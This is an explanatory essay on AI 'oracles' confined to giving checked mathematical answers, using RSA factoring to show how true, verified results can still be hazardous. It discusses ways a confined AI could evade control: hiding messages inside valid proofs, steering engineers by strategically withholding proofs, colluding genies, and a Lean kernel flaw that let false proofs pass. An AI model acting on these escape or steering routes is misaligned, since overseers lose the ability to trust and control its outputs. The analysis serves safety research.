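# Dangerous Mathematical Results from AI Systems That Only Give Answers

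## What does it mean to confine an AI to mathematical answers?

An answer-only AI is a system meant to affect the world only through the answers it returns. Writers on AI safety often call it an oracle. The proposal appeals to people who expect AI to become very capable before anyone can be sure of its goals. Its strictest version limits the system to mathematics. Someone writes a question in a formal language, the AI looks for an answer and a proof, and an ordinary computer program checks the proof before anyone relies on the answer.

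The check guards against wrong answers, but a correct answer can also do damage. Much of the encryption that protects payments, messages and software updates relies on large numbers being hard to split into their prime factors. If an AI produced a correct and fully checked method for doing that quickly, anyone who read it could use it to break that encryption. The AI could therefore enable serious harm while giving only mathematical answers, as its confinement requires.

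### Oracles and proof checkers

Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, distinguish a superintelligent oracle, which only answers questions and so influences the world only through its user, from a more limited oracle that a larger program queries about one subject. They count computer algebra systems, which work out integrals and solve equations, as primitive oracles of the second kind. An oracle that answered in ordinary prose might manipulate its user, which is one reason to restrict its answers to mathematics. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) raises a separate worry about access to an oracle, which it treats as a potentially powerful resource because any real system has limited capacity and someone has to choose whom it serves.

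A proof checker is a small program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, a computer does the checking. The most popular system among mathematicians is Lean, which is both a programming language and a tool for writing proofs. Its checking core, the kernel, is about 8,000 lines of code, according to *Lean*, the notes of an MIT lecture (Freer and Subramanian, 2026). Everything outside the kernel counts as untrusted search. The kernel checks the steps in the same way whether they came from a mathematician, a lucky guess or a hostile machine.

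Until recently, reaching this certainty took years of work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and came to some 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and that proof came to 13 million lines. Hales gives the figures for both proofs. Because AI can now write formal proofs this quickly, it is reasonable to demand one with every answer.

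The kernel does not check whether the theorem is the one its user had in mind. Freer and Subramanian call this specification risk. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of 3 or more. A careless Lean version also covers zero, which makes it false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a valid statement, although it cannot be proved. Sometimes the mismatch is larger. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code, and for around 38 of those the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

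Questions about factoring are short enough for a person to check by eye. The classification of finite simple groups is not, since one formal statement of it relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, by Xena's count. But even a short question can allow a trivial answer. If someone asks for two whole numbers whose product is 3233, "1 and 3233" is correct.

Proofs from an AI call for more suspicion than proofs from a colleague. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or mislead the reader, and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. In its strictest procedure, a person first writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. A tool named comparator then builds the AI's proof in a sandbox, a sealed environment where hostile code should do no harm.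 The tool exports the bare proof, replays it through one or more checkers outside the sandbox, and confirms that the theorem proved matches the one in the trusted file.

That procedure assumes that no bug affects all the checkers at once, and in July 2026 the assumption failed. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a false statement, from which any other statement can be proved. Comparator did not stop it. The independent checker nanoda did not have the flaw, but Ramana Kumar, who had discovered it, showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

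The repair went beyond patching: *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a new checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Breitner also reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. The new checker soon had a serious test when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code within a day, two tools confirmed that it proved the intended statement, and several checkers in different programming languages accepted it. These checks let people know that the theorem was true without trusting the AI or following its reasoning.

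### Proofs, certificates and verdicts

The AI's output can be anything from a whole method to a single bit. Factoring shows this range. Factoring a number means writing it as a product of smaller ones, such as 3233 = 53 × 61, where both factors are prime.

The least restrictive arrangement is to release the full proof or algorithm. For factoring, this would be a program that factors any number of a given length, with a formal proof that it always works and never takes more than a stated number of steps. Anyone who has the program can keep factoring numbers without consulting the AI again. A full proof does not always contain a method, though. As Freer and Subramanian note, one of Lean's standard axioms lets people prove that something exists without giving an example of it, so a proof that a fast factoring program exists might not include a program anyone can run.

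A certificate is a piece of data that lets anyone quickly confirm the answer to one instance of a problem. For example, 53 is a certificate that 3233 has a factor other than 1 and itself, which a single division confirms. Knowing how 3233 factors doesn't help with 4757, so someone would have to ask again about that number. Computer scientists use the label NP for the yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in a reasonable time.

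A verdict is a one-bit answer, such as "a valid proof was found", given without the proof. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes the mechanism. People write down a theorem, the AI passes its attempted proof to a checker, and the checker outputs one bit and discards the proof. The AI has no control over the wording of the answer and can only cause the predetermined bit to appear or fail to do so.

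In the case of factoring, confirmation that 3233 is composite would be of little use, because ordinary tests quickly recognise even very long composite numbers without finding a factor. A more informative result would be that some program shorter than a million characters factors every 617-digit number in fewer than 2⁶⁰ steps. (Without the limit on length, the statement would be trivially true, since a program could contain a table of all the answers.) People would learn from a "yes" that a practical method exists, but not how it works. They would learn much less from the absence of a "yes", because the statement might be false, or the AI might have failed to find a proof, or have found one and withheld it.

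Critics of verdicts complain that a system restricted to them is safe only because it is useless. A long enough series of verdicts can reveal a certificate, and certificates are useful. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* lists "cracking cryptographic systems" among the obvious things an oracle could do with them, and predicts that such uses would bring money and power to whoever controls the oracle.

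### The cryptography at stake

Cryptography protects messages against people who want to read or forge them, and cryptanalysis is the search for ways to defeat that protection. In symmetric encryption the sender and the receiver share one secret key. The simplest scheme is the one-time pad. The sender writes the message as a string of bits, takes an equally long string of random bits as the key, and flips each bit of the message wherever the key has a 1. With the key 0110, the message 1011 becomes 1101. The receiver flips the same bits again to recover 1011.

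An eavesdropper who sees 1101 learns nothing about the message except its length, no matter how fast their computer is, because for every possible four-bit message there is a key that would have produced 1101. This requires a key as long as everything one will ever send. Everyday schemes such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) use a short key, often of 128 bits, for any amount of data, so an attacker can in principle try every key until one yields a sensible message.

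How long that would take depends on the security level, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of operations the best known attack needs. A level of 128 bits means about 2¹²⁸ operations, or 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need around 10¹⁹ years. At 64 bits, the same machine would finish in about seven months. Each lost bit halves the work. Because the definition refers to the best *known* attack, the discovery of a better one can suddenly lower a scheme's security level without any change to the scheme.

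Two strangers who want to use symmetric encryption have to find a way to agree on a key. Public-key encryption solves this problem with a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. The classic example is RSA, named after its inventors Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, and small numbers are enough to show how it works.

The owner of the keys picks two primes, 53 and 61, and multiplies them to get n = 3233. The owner also computes (53 − 1) × (61 − 1) = 3120, which stays secret, and chooses an exponent e = 17 that shares no factor greater than 1 with 3120. The private exponent is d = 2753, chosen so that e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3120 (17 × 2753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3120 + 1). The owner publishes n and e and keeps d secret.

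To encrypt the message 65, a sender computes 65¹⁷ and keeps only the remainder on division by 3233. Repeated squaring makes this quick:

- 65² leaves 992
- 65⁴ leaves 1232
- 65⁸ leaves 1547
- 65¹⁶ leaves 789

One more multiplication by 65 gives 789 × 65 = 51,285, which leaves 2790. That is the encrypted message.

The owner decrypts it by computing 2790²⁷⁵³ in the same way. Since 2753 = 2048 + 512 + 128 + 64 + 1, only five of the repeated squares are needed. Their remainders modulo 3233 are 545, 134, 1765, 632 and 2790, and the product of these five numbers leaves the remainder 65. This works because, by a theorem of Leonhard Euler's, any number that shares no factor with 3233 leaves the remainder 1 when raised to the power 3120. Encrypting and then decrypting raises 65 to the power 46,801, which is the product of fifteen factors of 65³¹²⁰, each leaving the remainder 1, and one more 65.

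An eavesdropper sees 3233, 17 and 2790. Suppose they find that 3233 = 53 × 61. They can then compute 52 × 60 = 3120, just as the owner did, and look for d with Euclid's ancient method of repeated division:

- 3120 = 183 × 17 + 9
- 17 = 1 × 9 + 8
- 9 = 1 × 8 + 1

Working back up the lines gives 1 = 2 × 3120 − 367 × 17. So −367 has the property required of d, and adding 3120 gives the positive value 2753. The eavesdropper now has the private key. With real keys, whose n often has 617 digits, a computer still does these steps in a fraction of a second, and only the factoring is hard. The number 53 is a certificate in the sense used above, and it is also all an attacker needs to read every message encrypted with this public key.

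The same numbers also produce a digital signature, which shows that a message came from the holder of a private key. To sign 2790, the owner raises it to the private power d = 2753 and publishes the result, 65. Anyone can raise 65 to the public power 17, get 2790 back, and conclude that the signer knew d. Real systems sign a short digest of the message and add other safeguards. Computers use such signatures to check that software updates are genuine, so someone who steals or computes a private key can forge signatures as well as read encrypted messages.

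Many newer systems use elliptic curves instead of RSA. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, where x and y are remainders on division by a large prime. It comes with a rule for adding two points to get a third. The owner adds a fixed public point to itself k times, keeps k secret, and publishes the result. Recovering k from that result appears to be so hard that a 256-bit curve offers about the same 128-bit security level as a 3072-bit RSA number.

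All of these schemes except the one-time pad rest on hardness assumptions, which are unproved beliefs that no efficient method solves a given problem. They need these assumptions because a public key already contains the information an attacker wants. The number 3233, for example, fully determines its prime factors, 53 and 61, so the owner's only protection is the work of finding them. Nobody has proved that this work is unavoidable, and a proof for factoring would also establish that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some answers are easy to check but hard to find. Cryptographers rely on the fact that able people have attacked these problems for decades without success. That is good evidence of what people can do, but weaker evidence of what an AI could do if it searched differently or for longer.

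Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a sufficiently large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which is a partial exception to the record. Post-quantum cryptography is meant to resist both quantum and ordinary computers, but it also relies on the assumption that other problems are hard to solve, and most of those problems have been studied less than factoring.

### True information that does harm

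A fast factoring method would be an information hazard, a term coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the possibility of its spreading, when that information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sets aside the harm that false information can do. This definition limits the case for proof checkers, because a checker screens out only false answers and so removes no information hazards. It may even add to the danger, because an attacker who obtains a checked algorithm does not have to work out whether it is correct.

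Bostrom classifies information hazards by the form in which the information is conveyed. A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. A factoring program and the prime factor of one bank's key are both data hazards, although the program endangers every key and the factor only one. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which can be dangerous even without detailed data. The idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and sometimes merely showing that something is possible makes others more likely to achieve it. A verdict contains no dangerous data, but it can show that something is possible.

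An attention hazard can arise even when all the information is already public, because someone who wants to do harm has many avenues to search, and a pointer to the best one saves them that search. Suppose a careless device generates the RSA key 3551 and happens to reuse the prime 53 from another key, 3233. Euclid's method, which is more than two thousand years old, finds the common factor in three divisions, and this breaks both keys. An attacker could have known both keys and the method and still never thought to compare the keys.

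None of this settles what to do with a hazardous result. Bostrom catalogues the harms of information and deliberately leaves out its benefits. Keeping a result secret can also be risky, since an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

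## Which dangers does the confinement remove, and which does it leave?

The short dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* takes the idea of confinement to its limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote it with others for the online encyclopedia Arbital. In it, Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions. Each time Bob objects, she further restricts what can pass between the AI and the world.

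### Alice's retreats

Bob first objects that the AI's safety depends on people's ability to give it the goal of only answering questions, which is hard to define. He adds that an AI that acts in the world might stop others from building a dangerous one, a benefit Alice gives up by choosing an oracle. An oracle could hardly do that unless it wrote the code for an AI that acts, and then the oracle would be no easier to make safe than that AI.

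Alice moves the computer to a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link for the answers. Bob points out that the radio waves leaving the chamber depend on currents in the computer's transistors, which the AI might learn to control. Alice puts the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob replies that the AI can manipulate the person who reads the answers. Alice decides not to tell the AI that people exist, but Bob thinks it could infer a great deal from its own code.

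Next Alice limits the answer to a few bits. The AI could still send a message by choosing when to answer, so she fixes the time of the answer as well. Bob wonders what anyone could do with a few bits, and Alice suggests asking which of two policies is the better way out of the danger from AI. Bob would not trust the reply, because an AI with the wrong goals might coordinate with AIs that nobody has built yet and choose the policy that leads to a hostile AI.

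In Alice's last design, people choose the theorems in advance. The AI writes proofs in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. A verifier reads each proof and outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob agrees that this might work but calls it useless. Alice wants to ask about the Riemann hypothesis, and thinks the machine could advance mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob answers that MIRI's researchers rarely know which theorem they need, and he thinks such a box would put their own field a week or a month ahead. When Alice suggests that the AI could also propose theorems, Bob withdraws his approval, because that would restore a rich channel for influencing how people build AI.

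Bob's safety objections to these designs all concern an AI that has goals. Neither character asks what a reader with bad intentions could do with a true answer.

### The argument for confinement, premise by premise

The case for Alice's last design can be set out in four lines:

1. Harm needs an action.
2. The AI takes no action except to return an answer.
3. People fix the question and a program checks the proof, so the AI has no choice over what the answer says.
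4. Therefore the AI cannot cause harm.

Harm requires someone to act, but that can be the person who receives the AI's answer. For example, someone who is told that 53 is a factor of 3233 can work out the private key that belongs to 3233 and read its owner's messages.

Whether the AI can do anything besides answer depends on the engineering. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, suggests a metal cage that blocks radio signals, a concrete bunker and explosives that a human gatekeeper can set off. He prefers simple barriers to sophisticated ones because an AI might hack an advanced lock but cannot break through a wall. The proof checker is also part of the barrier, so the flaw in Lean's kernel in July 2026 was a weakness in the confinement. Even perfect confinement lets the answers out. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume that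 the AI has no other way to affect the world, and observe that it can still do so through its answers.

How much choice the AI has over an answer depends on what people let out of the box. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Paul Christiano (2010) imagines a hostile genie in a bottle whose messages must pass through a filter. If the filter lets through any valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the genie can send one that also encodes a threat. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the largest file of its kind according to SiliconANGLE, gives an idea of how much room a proof can have for hidden messages. Lean would have accepted the same theorem with the intermediate results in another order, or with thousands of unnecessary lines added, and a hostile author could have used that freedom to encode a message.

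People can remove the AI's freedom to choose among answers by asking a question with only one acceptable answer. If they ask for the smallest factor of 3233 greater than 1, the checker accepts only 53. The AI has taken no forbidden action and had no choice about the content, but the answer still breaks the key. So the conclusion is false even when the premises about the AI are true, because the premises describe only what the AI does, and the harm comes from what someone else can now do.

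### Steering and hazardous content

The argument conflates two dangers, steering and hazardous content. An AI steers when it chooses its answers for their effect on people. The central question in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* is whether an oracle considers the effects of its prediction when it chooses what to predict. Hazardous content does harm whatever the AI's goals are, even if it has none. For example, a pocket calculator has no goals, but one that could factor 617-digit numbers would break RSA encryption with the commonly used 2048-bit keys.

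One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs, the counterfactual oracle, removes the AI's incentive to steer the people who read its answers. At random times, an automatic system hides the AI's answer from everyone, waits for the true result and rewards the AI for accuracy. The rest of the time, people shut the AI down without a reward before reading its answer. Since only unread answers are rewarded, the AI answers as if nobody would ever see what it wrote.

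For many subjects this leaves published predictions inaccurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured the error with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, the first company earned 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0. When people did see it, each company earned 70% of that figure plus 60% of the network's prediction. For example, if a company would have earned 6 and the network predicted 6, it earned 7.8. Training reduced the network's error to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones, because publication changed the profits.

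Mathematics avoids this drawback, since 53 divides 3233 whether or not anyone reads about it. A computer can also check the factor at once, without waiting for events. Mathematics therefore seems especially well suited to a counterfactual oracle. But a counterfactual oracle that could factor a bank's public key would return the same prime as any other oracle that could do so. It would choose its answer as though nobody were going to read it, but someone who did read it could still use the prime to break the key.

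Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design restricts the length of answers. They estimate the shortest message that could lead people to release the AI and allow only shorter ones. This is a sensible way to limit persuasion, but it works poorly against leaking secrets, which can be very short. The smaller prime factor of a 617-digit RSA number has about 309 digits, which is 1,024 bits, or as much data as 128 characters of ordinary text. A limit strict enough to stop an AI from persuading people to release it might still let the whole factor through. A much tighter limit would keep the factor from fitting in a single answer, but a questioner could still collect it over many answers.

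In 2010, Christiano described how to get a solution that the AI has not hand-picked, but warned that people may still be in trouble if a *generic* solution is harmful. For example, almost all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity. Factoring is a clearer case, because every fast and practical factoring program breaks RSA, regardless of who wrote it or why.

The table sets the two dangers side by side for a question about factoring.

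| What leaves the box | What the AI can still choose | What the reader gains |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation in prose | Nearly everything, including arguments aimed at the reader | The method, if the explanation is correct |
| A program with a checked proof | Which of many correct programs to send, and how to write it | A way to break every RSA key of that length |
| The smallest factor of one number | Whether to answer | The private key that belongs to that number |
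| A verdict that a fast program exists | Whether to answer | The knowledge that a method exists |

Fixing the question and checking the proof reduce what the AI can choose, but not what the reader gains from the answer. The only way to reduce that gain is to give people less of the answer, and they would have to give up just as much if the AI were entirely trustworthy.

### Strategic silence

Even an AI that outputs only one checked bit can withhold it, and nobody outside can tell whether the AI withheld a proof or never found one. An AI could steer people by choosing which proofs to withhold.

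Suppose engineers have two designs for a control system, A and B. They ask an AI for a proof that A meets its specification, and plan to ask about B if they don't get one. Both designs meet the specification, but B has a weakness that the specification doesn't cover and that the AI aims to exploit. The AI gives no proof for A, then proves that B meets the specification, and the engineers build B. Everything the AI told them was true, but it still steered their choice by controlling when it succeeded and when it failed.

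Christiano tried to close this gap with incentives. Each genie gets ten minutes, and the filter reports only when that time is up, so the timing carries no message. The genie is freed if it delivers a proof and destroyed if it doesn't. A genie that cares about its own survival above all else should therefore deliver a proof whenever it can. Commenters replied that the questioner would need a different genie for each question, and that the genies might cooperate without communicating, because each could work out what the others would do in its position. They could all hold back the harmless proofs until the only one left carried a message that would help to free an AI serving them all. Others doubted that a genie would accept destruction for the sake of its successors. Christiano nevertheless added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all". The dispute depends on how such minds would reason,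 and nobody knows how to prove that.

People can partly guard against this by deciding beforehand which questions they will ask and what they will do after each possible reply, so that they don't change their plan if the AI gives no answer. This works only if they can foresee which questions will be useful. They can also look for signs that the AI is withholding answers. Armstrong proposes asking only questions that people could eventually answer themselves, and checking a random selection after the AI has replied, so that it cannot tell which replies will be checked. That would expose an AI that often withholds easy proofs, but it would help less with theorems beyond human reach, which are the reason for building the AI.

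The lack of a proof can also mislead defenders. A company might ask whether there is an attack on its encryption scheme below some number of steps, receive no proof, and put off replacing the scheme. It would be safer to treat the lack of a proof as no information, but then the company can learn from the box only that its encryption is weak, unless it asks directly for a proof that it is strong.

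### Safe but useless

Bob's other charge was that the safe version of the machine is useless. Arbital's *Oracle* likewise says that people might safely learn that a theorem has a proof, but that there is no apparent way to save the world with that ability. Yudkowsky makes the point more generally in MIRI's *AGI ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He writes that a sponge does nothing dangerous, but it will not stop another developer from destroying the world six months later. He thinks that if a system is strong enough to prevent that, we can't count on weakness to make it safe.

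By "useless," Bob means that the machine couldn't stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI, a test that most valuable things fail. Alice's hope for mathematics has proved much better founded than his dismissal suggests. Her own example, the Riemann hypothesis, now has a proof in Lean, which Alpöge released in November 2026. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It had written out its results in full in Lean, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Neither result meets Bob's objection, since neither makes the next AI any safer, but they show that proofs from an AI can be worth having by an ordinary standard.

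Bob's special meaning of "useless" also hides a gap in his reasoning. Stopping every AI project on Earth takes far more power than reading a bank's messages, so an answer can be useless in his sense and still do serious damage. Bob's agreement that the last design might be safe covers only the threat from the AI, which the design guards against well. It doesn't cover the danger from a full factoring program or from anyone who might want one.

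People looking for practical uses have quickly found this middle ground. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, an online essay, quotes Yudkowsky saying that if a machine-readable proof alone could save the world, he would switch to that line of research. The essay then looks for a way to do this, and proposes earning a great deal of money with a mathematical AI and funding an international organisation that detects dangerous AI research and persuades people to stop it. The AI's "first and most obvious use" for that organisation would be to attack the most widely used forms of cryptography. The essay proposes this attack for a good purpose, but criminals would want it too.

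A single answer can be more useful without being more dangerous. For example, the proof that a one-time pad hides everything about a message except its length is public, and reading it doesn't help an eavesdropper. Cryptographers also prove conditional results, which show that anyone who could break a certain scheme could also solve a certain hard problem. A new proof of this kind would let users see what the scheme's security depends on, without helping an attacker break it. *Provably safe systems* (2023) bases a programme on results that favour defenders. It argues that malicious AIs will very probably find the weaknesses in systems that have no proof of safety, and that people can check such a proof whatever the aims of the AI that wrote it.

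Nobody can guarantee that a question will have a reassuring answer. Suppose someone asks whether a program that handles passwords can ever be made to read memory it should not. If the program is sound, the answer is a proof, which helps only the people who rely on the program. If the program is faulty, the natural way to prove it is to give an input that triggers the fault, and that input may be most of an attack. If the designers released only proofs of soundness, they would withhold the answer when it was most valuable, because the owner of a faulty program needs to see the fault to repair it.

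Usefulness and danger are therefore much more closely linked in the machine than in any one of its answers. An AI that is good enough to find deep proofs about encryption schemes is probably good at finding attacks on them. Which of the two it produces depends on the questioner, and confinement doesn't restrict who that is. Armstrong gives this as a reason to prefer oracles. Groups with opposed values could never agree on what goals a safe independent AI should have, but they would all accept that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. In his words, "the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is not relevant" to that definition. This makes a safe oracle easier to specify, but it also means that an oracle can fully meet the definition while serving either man.

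### Blame and the size of the risk

Defenders of the proposal can reply that the AI only returned a true statement about numbers, and that the person who used it to steal is responsible for the theft. Writers on oracles have tended to treat such misuse as a side issue. Armstrong grants in passing that owners could use an oracle "in selfish or destructive ways", then asks whether the oracle itself is dangerous. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, does list the possibility that people will misuse an oracle that works exactly as intended.

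The reply is fair about who is to blame, but the expected harm depends on how many people get the answer, how many of them would misuse it, and how much damage each could do. Suppose that 10,000 people read a working factoring program and one in a thousand is willing to misuse it. There are now ten attackers where before there may have been none, and the fact that they are fully to blame does not reduce the harm to their victims.

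The threat of punishment can lower the risk if it deters people, and it works best when someone can identify the culprit. A person who has recorded encrypted messages and later obtains the private key can decrypt them at home, without accessing the victim's computers or leaving a trace there. Governments that spy on one another have little to fear from a court even if they are identified.

The reply is more useful as a guide to where safeguards could go. If every harm of this kind depends on someone reading the answers, rules about who may ask questions, what they may ask and who sees the answers can reduce the harm. The people who run the machine would have to make and enforce those rules, because a proof checker tests only whether a proof is correct and would accept a valid proof that an attack works.

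## When does a mathematical result become a capability for its reader?

Most theorems give their readers no new power over anyone. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s settled a question more than 350 years old, and no bank had to change its software because of it. A practical factoring program would let its readers break keys on the day it appeared. Five conditions separate the two cases:

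1. The result supplies a method, and not only the knowledge that one exists.
2. The method is affordable at the sizes people use.
3. It works against the scheme people use, and not only against a simplified version.
4. The reader needs nothing scarce besides the result.
5. The defenders cannot replace the target first.

A result that meets all five is dangerous as soon as someone reads it. One that doesn't may still meet them later, because computers become cheaper and other people improve on published methods.

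### The five conditions

A proof that something exists often gives an attacker no method for finding it. For example, a hash function turns a message into a short digest, often 256 bits long, that computers sign in place of the whole message. There are more possible messages than digests, so at least two messages must share a digest. Anyone who found a harmless message with the same digest as a harmful one could get the first signed and attach the signature to the second. The counting argument proves that messages with the same digest exist, but it has not helped anyone find a pair for SHA-256, a widely used hash function.

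The method must also be feasible to run on numbers of realistic size. In 2026 an engineer at the start-up Cognition factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number from a public list of challenges, according to Scientific American. Keys in common use have 617 digits, and by the standard estimate for the best known method, factoring one would take tens of billions of times as much work.

A method's efficiency in theory can be a misleading guide to whether it is practical. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A factoring method that took n¹¹ steps for an n-bit key would qualify, but it would need 2¹²¹ steps for a 2048-bit key. The best known method, which is not polynomial, needs only about 2¹¹². An attack that is inefficient in theory can also be practical. Trying every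 key is the crudest attack, but it works against the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American standard before AES, because DES keys had only 56 bits. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would get through all of them in 20 hours.

Researchers often begin by attacking a weakened version of a scheme, or the mathematical problem behind it, and either attack may not carry over to the full scheme. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) points out that weakening a hardness assumption does not necessarily break a standardised scheme. Neither of the two attacks that Anthropic published in July 2026 breaks one. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, one is on a weaker variant of AES and the other is on HAWK, a signature scheme still under evaluation. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Some notes about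 Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that the HAWK attack does not transfer to the related scheme Falcon, which relies on a different hard problem.

Some attacks also require something that few people have, such as special hardware, rare skill or a great deal of the victim's data. Mitsuru Matsui's 1993 attack on DES takes less computation than trying every key, but the attacker must first collect about 2⁴³ blocks of known text (some 70 terabytes) from a single victim, together with their encrypted forms. Trying every key needs only a block or two, so it is the better method for most attackers.

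How much time defenders have also matters. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Cryptographic Agility and Interoperability* (2017), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin warned that nobody can replace an algorithm overnight. Replacement also protects signatures better than it protects secrets. Once computers stop accepting signatures from a broken scheme, a forger gains little by making them. But if an eavesdropper has already recorded a message encrypted under the old scheme, the sender cannot re-encrypt that copy.

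### A factoring program and a weapon design

The blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, one of Bostrom's examples of a data hazard, gives its reader a detailed method, but the reader still needs fissile material, precision machinery, people who can use both, and years of undetected work. States guard the material and watch for suspicious purchases, so a leaked design isn't enough to produce a weapon. Someone with a practical factoring program needs only a computer, and governments can't guard computers the way they guard fissile material.

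Copying widens the gap between a blueprint and a program. If ten thousand people obtain a blueprint, each still has to pay for a weapon, whereas a program can be copied for almost nothing and every copy works as well as the first. One skilled person could also add a simple interface so that users would need no mathematics.

A weapon builder can't be certain that a new design works without testing it, which is expensive and may attract attention. But anyone who uses a factoring program can check each answer by multiplying the factors, so they don't have to trust the program or the person or AI that wrote it. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) argues that being easy to check also makes codebreaking a good subject for training AI, since recovering the key is a clear signal of success.

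A formal proof matters much less to an attacker than to a mathematician. A thief would be content with an unproven program that factored one key in ten. The operators of an answer-only AI might release only programs with checked proofs, but this would remove unreliable programs without making the rest any safer.

The damage from a factoring program would be easier to limit than the damage from a weapon in one respect, because people can replace an encryption scheme but can't replace a city or redesign the human body to survive the weapon. New keys and software would eventually protect new messages, although messages already recorded would remain exposed.

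### Why the Riemann hypothesis does not help with factoring

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the primes are spread among the whole numbers. A standard formula gives an estimate of 50,849,235 primes below a billion, and the true number is 50,847,534. The hypothesis, which Alpöge proved in November 2026, guarantees that the error in such estimates never grows much faster than the square root of the number up to which the primes are counted.

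Petar Boyvalenkov, director of the mathematics institute of the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, explains in Darik News' *Може ли AI да разбие криптирането* ("Can AI break encryption") why the theorem doesn't threaten RSA. It describes how many primes there are on average, but breaking a key requires finding the factors of one particular number. Even an attacker who knew exactly how many 309-digit primes exist would be no closer to finding the two that make up a given key.

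Boyvalenkov also expects no direct practical consequences because everyone had long worked as if the hypothesis were true. If a factoring method had depended on the hypothesis, attackers could have assumed it too, tried the method decades ago, and immediately checked the factors by multiplying them.

The theorem does apply to testing whether a number is prime, but it changes little there. The encyclopedia article *Galactic algorithm* describes a version of the Miller–Rabin test that always gives the right answer in polynomial time if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds. Alpöge's release also proved that hypothesis in the form the test needs. The proof makes that guarantee unconditional but doesn't make the test faster. The test also doesn't find factors, so it is more useful for making cryptographic keys than for breaking them.

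Some users of cryptography worried anyway. The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026) reports that Zakura, a team working on the cryptocurrency Zcash, urged people to leave an older part of the system. Zakura cited the Riemann proof and unsubstantiated rumours about factoring, but called practical breaks "highly speculative". In the same article, analysts at the brokerage K33 observe that the Riemann proof does not itself provide a way to attack cryptography.

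Theorems can rule out a possible attack. One idea for breaking RSA encryption is to turn the number to be factored into a polynomial, using its binary digits as coefficients, because computers factor polynomials quickly. For example, 15 is 1111 in binary, which gives x³ + x² + x + 1. This factors into (x + 1)(x² + 1), and setting x to 2 gives 3 × 5. The trick fails for 55, which is 110111 in binary, because x⁵ + x⁴ + x² + x + 1 can't be factored, even though 55 is 5 × 11. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Seal Back Door to Breaking RSA Encryption* (2018) describes a proof that virtually all polynomials of this type can't be factored either, so the trick is of no use against real keys.

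### Galactic algorithms

A galactic algorithm is faster than its alternatives only on inputs larger than any used in practice. If one method takes n² steps on an input of size n and another takes 10³⁰ × n, the second is faster only when n exceeds 10³⁰, the crossover point. Theorists generally ignore constant factors such as 10³⁰ because they study how the number of steps grows with n, but anyone who runs the algorithm has to take them into account.

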